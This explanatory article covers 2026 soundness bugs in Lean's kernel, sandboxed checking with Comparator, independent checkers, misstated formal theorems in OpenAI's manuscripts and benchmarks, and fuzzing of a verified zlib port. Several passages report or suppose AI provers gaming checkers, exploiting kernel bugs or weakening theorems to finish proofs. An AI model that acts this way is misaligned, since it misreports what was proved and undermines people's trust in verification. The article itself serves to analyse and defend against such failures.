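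It is unclear how an AI-assisted proof came to combine two such recent discoveries. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough for several people to find such bugs at about the same time. If the model had seen the report, then publishing a bug in one checker helps people attack anyone who has not yet updated it, but if Breitner is right, attackers can find such bugs without a published report.

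De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. That is reasonable, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. But the March argument for independent checkers is weaker against someone who can test a proof privately on every checker and publish it only when all of them accept it.

### Comparator and the bugs it can stop

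Lean's developers recommend a program called Comparator for checking proofs from people or AI systems that might cheat. The user writes a trusted file that states the theorem. Comparator runs the submitted code in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer, and takes out only a file of definitions and proof terms. That file is plain data and cannot run code. Comparator can then compare the theorem in it with the trusted statement, and a kernel in a separate process can check the proof.

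This protects the kernel from tampering. A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers had repaired another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit that bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference points out that such a program already had more direct ways of getting bad proofs accepted. Comparator blocks them all by keeping the program away from the kernel. DeMillo and Lipton also mention attacks that got false axioms past Lean's own auditing commands. A user who runs those commands in a Lean session that has already loaded the untrusted code faces much the same risk.

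Comparator would not have caught the Collatz bug. The faulty definition was part of the exported data, so Comparator would have passed it to the kernel, which would have accepted it. After the incident, the developers set the public Comparator website to also run nanoda by default.

They also looked for more bugs with the help of Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several other mistakes in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five repair soundness faults, a sixth repairs a possible one, and most of the others add precautions. Only two of the faults could get a false proof past Comparator when it used Lean's kernel alone. One was the Collatz bug. The other, found in the search with OpenAI's system, was that the kernel did not recognise every expression that could amount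 to Prop, the level in Lean's hierarchy of types that holds propositions.

According to de Moura, nanoda caught every mistake that OpenAI's system found. This is better evidence for independent checkers than the Collatz case is against them, because nobody had designed those exploits with nanoda in mind. But the exploits targeted a different program, so a search aimed at both programs would be a harder test.

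A sound kernel does not guarantee that what a user sees on screen is right. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits displayed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean 4.33.1, with the blue ticks that normally mean Lean has checked it. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the error to a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was not a soundness bug in the kernel, but it would have misled someone who looked only at the ticks just as badly.

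### How many bugs remain

The Collatz bug had probably been in Lean's kernel for years before anyone reported it in July 2026. VulnCheck's list of affected versions goes back to the start of Lean 4, and lean4lean's port of the same code suggests the bug was there in 2023. A long record without known bugs is some evidence that a kernel is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well people have searched.

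Breitner describes a short spike in reported bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel, the other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Before that, people had found very few bugs in Lean that could let a false theorem through. Better searching must explain some of the spike, because at least the Collatz bug was not new. The number of reported bugs may therefore fall as the old ones run out, provided developers do not add new ones.

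### Paulson's objection to Lean's design

Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, asked why Lean's kernel had to deal with nested types at all. He objects to how much of Lean people must trust. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he is not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and may have a monstrous one that nobody has found.

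The argument borrows a line from Bertrand Russell, who wrote that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. Lean's kernel postulates inductive types, meaning it has special code to accept them. In Isabelle/HOL, the main version of Isabelle, the developers derive them from a few basic principles. For example, one can define the even numbers using an operation that takes any set X of natural numbers and returns 0 together with n + 2 for every n in X. Enlarging X never removes anything from the result, and by a general theorem, any such operation has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged. Here that set is 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the usual rule of induction for even numbers follows as a theorem. Recursive functions need a similar but more tedious construction.

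Isabelle carries out these constructions automatically with a program outside the kernel. If that program contains a mistake, the kernel will reject some step and the definition will fail, whereas the same mistake inside a kernel can produce a proof of False. Paulson notes that several of Rocq's soundness bugs also came from kernel code for recursive functions. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which keep their kernels very small. He says that Isabelle has had slightly more bugs than those two but far fewer than "certain other systems".

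Paulson is equally sceptical of proof terms. They use a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent check also missed the error. Paulson blames the kernel's error on proof terms, because only the logics that have them seem to need so much in their kernels.

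De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, does not mention Paulson, but it defends proof terms on a point that Paulson's post leaves out. An abstract type protects the theorems in an LCF system from code that follows the rules of the programming language, but not from code that alters memory or from a faulty compiler. Proof terms let people check a proof in a clean process on another computer, away from whatever produced it. This mattered little for most of the history of proof assistants, when colleagues usually sent one another honest proofs, but it matters a great deal when an AI agent that may be looking for shortcuts has written the code.

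The memory overhead is real, but Paulson's claim about independent checkers was soon out of date, or nearly so. Lean's kernel accepted proofs that used the bugs OpenAI's system found, and nanoda rejected them. Paulson could reply that an AI, not nanoda, exposed the bugs by attacking the kernel, and that people learned afterwards that nanoda was immune. A clear counterexample to his claim would be a proof that someone believed until a second checker rejected it.

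Paulson has the stronger argument about the size of the kernel, and Lean's developers have since moved toward his position. In August 2026 Breitner released a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types out of five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the right rules. Paulson had wondered why logics like Lean's could not do this "honest toil", and supposed that the reason was technical. Breitner's account suggests that the difficulty lies in how Lean handles equality. The kernel treats some expressions as equal automatically because one computes to the other, whereas the tool supplies proofs that they are equal. Those proofs are enough mathematically, but existing Lean code relies on the automatic kind of equality. So the developers are simplifying the kernel and its logic step by step instead of replacing the inductive types.

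### More checkers, and a bet

Lean's developers have also added more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs competing checkers on a collection of test files, each marked as a proof to accept or a proof to reject. One file, Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, omits the induction hypothesis from the rule that Lean generates for recursion over a type. It uses the omission to prove False, so a sound checker must reject it. The developers also added the Collatz exploit to the tests. By December 2026 the Arena had 36 checkers, according to Breitner. Passing the tests shows that a checker does not have the known bugs, and every new exploit extends what the tests cover.

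Since October 2026, ordinary users have been able to recheck their work with one command, `lake check`. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that it exports a project and checks it again with the official kernel in a sandbox. A stricter "paranoid" mode adds nanoda, lean4lean and two newer checkers that come with proofs about their own correctness. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damage to its memory, where the normal version might give a wrong answer. To fool this mode, an attacker needs a single proof that passes every checker.

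The size of proofs may come to limit independent checking. Besides the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, de Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and plans for libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the present method of exporting everything and rechecking it from the start does not scale that far. If only the official kernel can handle the largest AI-written proofs, those proofs will get the least independent checking, even though people are also least likely to read them.

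The security researcher who commented on Kumar's disproof has bet a Lean programmer at the Mathlib Initiative, which supports mathlib, $256 that a worse case will follow. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time examining and discussing the proof.

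The researcher reasons that AI companies will train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training keeps producing models that cheat. The programmer mostly agrees and expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks people will notice in time. A proof that exploits a bug tends to look strange when someone examines it in another way. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code, Lean's front end reports an error at once. Programmers could run that test automatically on every definition in a large proof. The programmer worries more about a small exploit somewhere in 100 million lines of otherwise normal code.

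The July case does not settle which of them is right. Gopinathan isolated the bug after three days, longer than the bet allows, but reviewers did not need to understand the bug to see that the proof was invalid. They also had good reason to be suspicious, because hardly anyone expected the Collatz conjecture to be false. Experts would be less likely to question a false proof of something they already believed, and a false proof of a minor lemma might never be read by two experts. The researcher could also win without any bug in Lean, because the bet counts a valid proof of a subtly wrong statement as flawed, and 36 sound checkers would all accept such a proof.

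## The Lean code behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Even with a perfect kernel, someone has to check whether the formal statement is the theorem people think it is. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean code, which raised this question for hundreds of theorems at once. Such code usually comes from autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a language that a proof assistant can check.

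### How many of the manuscripts have Lean code

The published counts seem to conflict. DeMillo and Lipton write that Lean code verified 162 of the papers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes on the blog Xena that around 45 per cent of the papers have some Lean code, which would be about 325, and also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code.

The figures have different dates and standards. According to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), published on a French news site two days after the release, the 162 are manuscripts whose main result Lean had verified. Buzzard, writing five weeks later, counted papers with any Lean code. He estimates that only about 38 of the 290 formalisations leave out the main theorem. That leaves about 252, so the looser standard explains only part of the gap. OpenAI probably added the others in the meantime, since it promised more formalisations "as we obtain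 them" in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. There may be fewer theorems than papers because some results take up several papers; OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families.

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the day after the release had no Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel catches this sort of mistake. OpenAI had warned readers that some "unformalized results could have issues", according to a note quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

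### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because someone checked it in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it should?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Readers can use software to answer all of these except the first, but they may need a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted his files, and tried to compile it. His machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which few readers have at home.

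The question about axioms matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof, and anyone can add one. Someone could declare a theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and most mathematics needs at most three. On Reservoir, Lean's package index, a sample configuration for Comparator permits only those three: that equivalent propositions are equal, a rule for constructing quotients, and the axiom of choice. Answering the fourth question now takes a single command, which de Moura introduced in October.

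Artificial Wasteland, a website with 26 Lean files behind its pages, asked all four questions about its own work. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems now listed the axiom of choice, which the pages had not mentioned. The added axiom was harmless because the new version had only proved a routine fact in a different way. But thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved, and running another kernel would not have revealed any of them.

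Buzzard says that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody has yet answered all four questions. He has no reason to expect the papers to fail.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean. The first line names the statement `FermatsLastTheorem`, and the second is the claim that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, both sides are 0. Requiring only *c* to be positive would not fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement has to require *a* and *b* to be positive, which makes *c* positive in any solution.

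Lean compiles these two lines without an error because they only define a statement, which doesn't have to be true. Lean would reject any proof of the false statement, so anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version covered only odd values of *a*, *b* and *c*. The sum of two odd numbers is even, so *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* could never equal the odd number *cⁿ*. Lean would accept this very short proof, and the result could still have the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

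About 38 of OpenAI's 290 formalisations, or 13 per cent, don't state the paper's main theorem at all. Buzzard's example is a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in its own right, but checking it in Lean does not verify the conjecture. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the Lean code for another manuscript, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same gap.

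OpenAI never said that this code proved the main theorems. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. A reader who sees a paper with a famous conjecture in its title and a folder of Lean code next to it may wrongly assume that the code proves the conjecture. OpenAI stores the Lech statement in a folder of challenge files for Comparator. Someone who ran Comparator without reading the statement would get a correct verdict on Corollary 5.4 and might mistake it for a verdict on Lech's conjecture.

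### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Someone who knows Lean can check the two lines about Fermat in a minute, because they use only basic notions. Other statements depend on many more definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, has received a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry. The statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code, because mathlib lacks some of the definitions it needs.

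The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem is stated in a file in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and that file imports more than 250,000 lines of the library. Around 5,600 of these lines are crucial because they define the groups on the list, including the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Mathlib still lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the groups carefully. Until someone checks them, they are part of the trusted base for the claim that Axiom has proved the classification.

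DeMillo and Lipton's first of three objections to machine-checked mathematics concerns definitions. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler assumed that a solid was in one piece, with no holes or cavities, but had no formal way to say so. A picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical cavity gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to reach a rigorous definition. DeMillo and Lipton argue that definitions for today's open problems are just as easy to get wrong, and that an AI can misread one and produce a "flawless" proof of a trivial or irrelevant version of the problem.

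That can certainly happen, as the odd-numbered Fermat shows. Euler's case is a weaker example. His formula is false for some solids that an ordinary reading of "polyhedron" allows, such as picture frames. A false formal statement has no proof, so in Lean he would either have excluded those solids from his definition or failed to prove the theorem. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on interesting theorems because people will keep revising the definitions, but Lean had already accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when they wrote this.

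Their complaint about wasted time is stronger. They say mathematicians who want to audit OpenAI's proofs must first spend days working out whether the AI understood the question. Some of this work has lasting value, though, because a definition that people have checked and added to mathlib can be reused in later theorems.

The work is also much lighter for someone who already knows what the theorem should say. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor to check confidently that an AI had correctly formalised Taylor's own research papers. Taylor often guides the definitions and statements and leaves the proofs to the AI. No person wrote OpenAI's manuscripts, so their readers lack an author's knowledge of the theorem and have to compare the formal statement with the literature on each problem.

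### Whether a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard remarks that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's formal statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence against some mistakes but not others. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, and the formal statement would be false. A proof therefore makes that mistake very unlikely. But if one family were defined so loosely that it covered every finite simple group, the statement would be true and almost trivial, and the proof would be no evidence against the mistake. Someone checking the 5,600 lines could save effort by looking mainly for definitions on the list that admit too much.

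How much a proof should raise confidence that a theorem was formalised correctly depends on which kind of mistake is likely. Suppose an AI can prove 60 per cent of correctly formalised theorems. If most wrong versions are false, it might prove only 2 per cent of them, so finding a proof multiplies the odds that the formalisation is correct by 60/2, or 30. If most wrong versions are too easy, it might prove 90 per cent of them, so finding a proof multiplies the odds by 60/90 and is a reason to be slightly less confident. A long proof that needs all the ideas experts expected is also reassuring, while a five-line proof of a famous conjecture is a reason to recheck the statement.

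In practice, mistakes in formal statements make some problems impossible to prove and others easier than intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five sets of problems that AI developers use to measure how well their systems prove theorems in Lean. In one test they corrected 20 formal statements that mistakes had made impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, and afterwards solved 3 and 2. The zeros were inevitable unless Lean itself was at fault, but they confirm that a proof rules out this kind of error. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, some formal statements were weaker than the problems they were meant to express, and the provers solved fewer of them after people repaired them.

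Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved an open problem, number 124 in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed that the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős intended. The AI's proof helped people find the mistake, but only because someone thought it was suspiciously easy.

### An audit of five benchmarks

The audit also shows how formal statements can go wrong. One problem, from a 1991 olympiad, has 997 points in the plane, with the midpoint of each pair coloured red. The task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different. If they are all in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal statement was false.

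Another problem concerns a sequence of numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. For every positive *n*, the terms *a_d* over all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2*ⁿ*, and the task is to show that *n* divides *a_n*. The Lean version assumes the same rule for every natural number *n*, including 0. Lean defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies that 0 = 1, which makes the problem trivial, since anything follows from a contradiction. The same oversight about 0 made Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem impossible to prove.

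Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such faults and ran them on 13 published versions of the five benchmarks. The programs reported 4,833 findings. For 398 of these (399 in one passage of the paper), they produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement could not be proved, was trivially true or relied on an unsound axiom.

Dividing these figures by the 10,318 problems would not give an error rate. The total includes seven versions of miniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems. Two of them contain the same statements, divided up differently, and each contribute the same 74 findings. A single statement can also set off several warnings. Most findings are only warnings, for example that a formula divides by something without ruling out zero, which Lean allows and which may do no harm. The 398 certified faults are also unevenly spread. ProverBench, a benchmark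 with 325 problems, accounts for 208 of them, and the programs found 199 uses of axioms there.

The programs can spot a division by zero, but not a missing assumption that only someone who understands the problem would look for. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 certified findings for 5,560 problems, so at most about 2.5 per cent of its statements have a certified fault, though the true share of wrong statements could be higher.

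Ammanamanchi and colleagues used AI models to look for the subtler errors in 92 problems. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only about a quarter of its reports were right. They recommend using such models to choose which statements a person should read. This advice also makes sense for OpenAI's manuscripts, although the problems in these benchmarks are mostly short exercises, and an open research problem may need thousands of lines of definitions.

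### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

A formal statement can match the paper's theorem while the formal proof differs from the written one. This is the subject of a dispute about another OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI released a proof that it can, as a paper and as Lean code. Hales lists the result, which is for a fluid acted on by an outside force, among theorems that people have formalised.

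In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but deny that it shows the written proof is correct. An AI that formalises a proof typically keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't check whether the code still follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI has to find a different one to succeed.

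They demonstrate this with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this inequality, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial gives 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A person who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have believed the bad proof.

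The Navier–Stokes paper contains an estimate that is stronger than its nearest counterpart in Lean. It concerns a function *F* on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and a second function *G* whose rate of change in one fixed direction is *F*. To bound the first *m* derivatives of *G*, the paper's version requires bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean version requires bounds on the first *m* + 5.

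The difference comes from how the two proofs add up the waves, with frequencies *k*, that make up *F*. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, the wave with frequency *k* has a size of at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4). Going from *F* to the second function can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives by a further (1 + |*k*|)*ᵐ*. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)⁻³. In two dimensions these bounds have a finite sum, because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁴, which also has a finite sum. The paper's standard argument therefore works despite the mismatch, but Lean checked a slightly different one.

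Their other main example is a bound on the effect of pressure, which both proofs use to show that two solutions are the same. The written bound depends on one measure of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The paper cites a textbook theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses a special case that is much easier to prove. The AI may have taken the route that needed less formal groundwork.

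Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they don't claim it is wrong. How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the paper. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs to know that solutions can blow up, provided its statement is right. Someone who wants to use the estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives in new work can't rely on Lean for it, and would have to check the paper's argument or settle for *m* + 5. Anyone who wants to learn why the theorem is true would also have to check the paper's argument. Taylor uses full autoformalisation for the more modest purpose of quickly checking that a theorem is correct.

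Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. That hierarchy includes the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer program can solve in general. Their reason is that whether a phrase in a text refers to anything may depend on the answer to such a problem. This result is about all possible texts, so it rules out a translator that never fails, but it has little bearing on whether someone can compare one lemma with one Lean theorem, as Bastounis and colleagues did themselves.

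ChatGPT helped them, taking about three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches. Their prompts had already named the passage and said they suspected a bad translation, so the model's agreement is weak evidence on its own. But its answers cited particular lines of Lean code, which a person could look up. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the problem, they note, because someone would have to check that translation too. A more modest remedy would be for authors to name the corresponding Lean theorem next to each lemma in a paper, and to state the lemma with the bound that Lean checked.

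## A decompression program proved correct and the bugs found around it

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so people can use it to prove theorems about programs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), de Moura announced that an AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved key properties of the result. Two months later Kiran Gopinathan, who later isolated the Collatz bug, tested the Lean version and found two bugs, neither of which contradicts the proof.

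### What the theorem covers

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, ran the experiment with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, called lean-zip, which passed the original library's tests. The next step was to prove theorems about lean-zip. The last step, unfinished in February, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one.

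According to the main theorem, compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the zlib format. The proof relied on "fuel", a budget of steps that guarantees a function will finish, and Claude chose a limit for which the budget was sure to be enough. De Moura expected such artifacts of the proof to disappear as AI improved. By June, slides on Lean's website showed a newer version of the theorem, in which whoever calls the decompressor sets the limit.

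This theorem is weaker than it may sound. Two functions that simply copied their input would satisfy it, because "decompressing" the copy gives back the original. The tests, or further theorems about the format, are needed to rule that out. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, while people often decompress files from elsewhere, some corrupt or malicious. Finally, the theorem is about the Lean code, and only the tests connect lean-zip with the widely used C library.

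In the announcement, De Moura contrasts proofs with tests, which an AI can pass by hard-coding the expected answers, and writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". If the kernel is sound, an AI cannot get a false theorem accepted. But it can satisfy a weak theorem with a useless program, so someone still has to judge whether the theorem is strong enough. Nothing suggests that Claude took such a shortcut with lean-zip.

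### 105 million test runs

Gopinathan used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, to look for crashes. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), another Claude agent did most of the work. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up early if it learned that the code "had no bugs". The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect illegal uses of memory, and wrote 48 files by hand based on known weaknesses in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found four inputs that crashed the program, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

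That result is impressive for a compression program, but the theorem explains only part of it. The theorem covers recovery of the original data, not memory errors. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system and its rules for recursion. A Lean program with no theorems would have much of the same protection.

Both bugs involve a 156-byte ZIP archive that gives a false size for the file inside it. Lean-zip's archive reader tries to allocate that many bytes of memory without comparing the number with the archive's real size. If the false size is several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program runs out of memory and crashes. An attacker could use this for a denial of service, for example by repeatedly crashing a website that unpacks uploaded files. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

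A claim of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in the size field, has a worse effect. Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs use to manage memory, adds 24 bytes for its own records. The total, 2⁶⁴ + 23, is too big for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. So the runtime reserves about 23 bytes, and the program reads far more data than that into the space, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the fault. Gopinathan later added that a fix was pending.

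The denial of service comes from a specification gap. A reliable unpacking program should survive bad archives, but lean-zip had no theorems about its archive reader. The overflow is a fault in the trusted base. Lean's kernel, which is separate from the runtime, checked a theorem about two mathematical functions, and the compiled program behaves like those functions only if the compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware all work. A proof that the reader never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have prevented a false size from triggering either bug in lean-zip, although the overflow could still have affected other Lean programs.

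### The headline and a better label

Many readers took the title of Gopinathan's post to mean that Lean had accepted a false proof. Critics compared it to announcing that a test suite had "proved" a program free of bugs, then finding a bug in a file the tests didn't cover. Defenders replied that people run whole programs, so a buffer overflow can lose them money even if the fault is in the runtime.

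The critics are right that the title is misleading, since what Lean proved is still true. But the title was a response to claims about the proof that were just as misleading. Gopinathan understood the announcement to mean that Lean guaranteed lean-zip to be entirely free of implementation bugs. A month after the fuzzing, de Moura's *Lean* (2026), the slides for a talk at the University of Washington, still described the AI as having "proved the code correct", and so did the June slides.

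For the February version of lean-zip, a label of the kind that Keles asks for, naming what was proved and what the proof relies on, might read:

Lean has checked a proof that compressing data under 1 gigabyte with lean-zip, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. This guarantee depends on Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the operating system and the hardware working correctly. The proof does not cover the ZIP archive reader or the amount of memory the program needs.

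Such labels matter more now that AI has made proofs far more numerous without adding reviewers. Keles argues that people could once assume a proved property was not trivial, because researchers' reputations depended on the quality of such work, which others reviewed and built on. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem when it runs into a bug.

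### Earlier tests of proved software

Gopinathan compares the lean-zip result to *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011). They generated random C programs, each with only one correct result, and compared what happened when different compilers translated them. They reported more than 325 bugs over three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct.

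CompCert produced wrong code too. Six of the bugs were in its front end, the part that first interprets the source code, which nobody had proved correct. One of them made CompCert incorrectly compare −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert generated instructions with numbers that were too big, and the assembler, the next program in the chain, caught them. The researchers found no bugs in the proved optimisation stages after about six years of processor time on CompCert, but they did find bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested.

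Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and other resources. For example, one system deleted its old snapshot of the data before safely saving the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data.
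- Three were in the verification tools. When the prover crashed, one system's build tool reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false.
- Two were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines of one system to switch off its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to include this protection.

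Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved systems' protocols (the rules by which the servers agree), though they looked for them specifically during more than eight months of work. A year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs included 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are much larger and have far more users.

So the faults again lay outside what people had proved, but not always outside the proved code. In one of the eleven cases, a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the server helping it catch up ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function that crashed came directly from proved code, but the proof guaranteed only its results and not that it would have enough memory to compute them.

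Some of this pattern is unsurprising, because a bug can violate a theorem proved about a program only through a fault in the trusted base. It matters more whether the theorem rules out bugs that programmers actually make. The theorems for CompCert and the distributed systems did, since similar software without proofs had bugs in the parts those theorems covered. The evidence for lean-zip is weaker because the fuzzing mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, not for data changed by compression and decompression.

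Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the boundary between proved and unproved code, and their toolkit for this detects 13 of the 16 bugs, though not the stack overflow. Both bugs that Gopinathan found were just outside such a boundary.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Another remedy is to prove more of the software that actually runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs apply to the compiled code, not the source code.

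The specifications came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes any input it receives to a library. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site OpenNET, Anthropic's project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then proved, in about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, that the programs would not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code) at 239 entry points.

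Fuzzing cannot come close to this coverage. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs, roughly 40 times as many inputs as Gopinathan's agent tried in total. OpenNET reports that Claude, while attempting the proofs, also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

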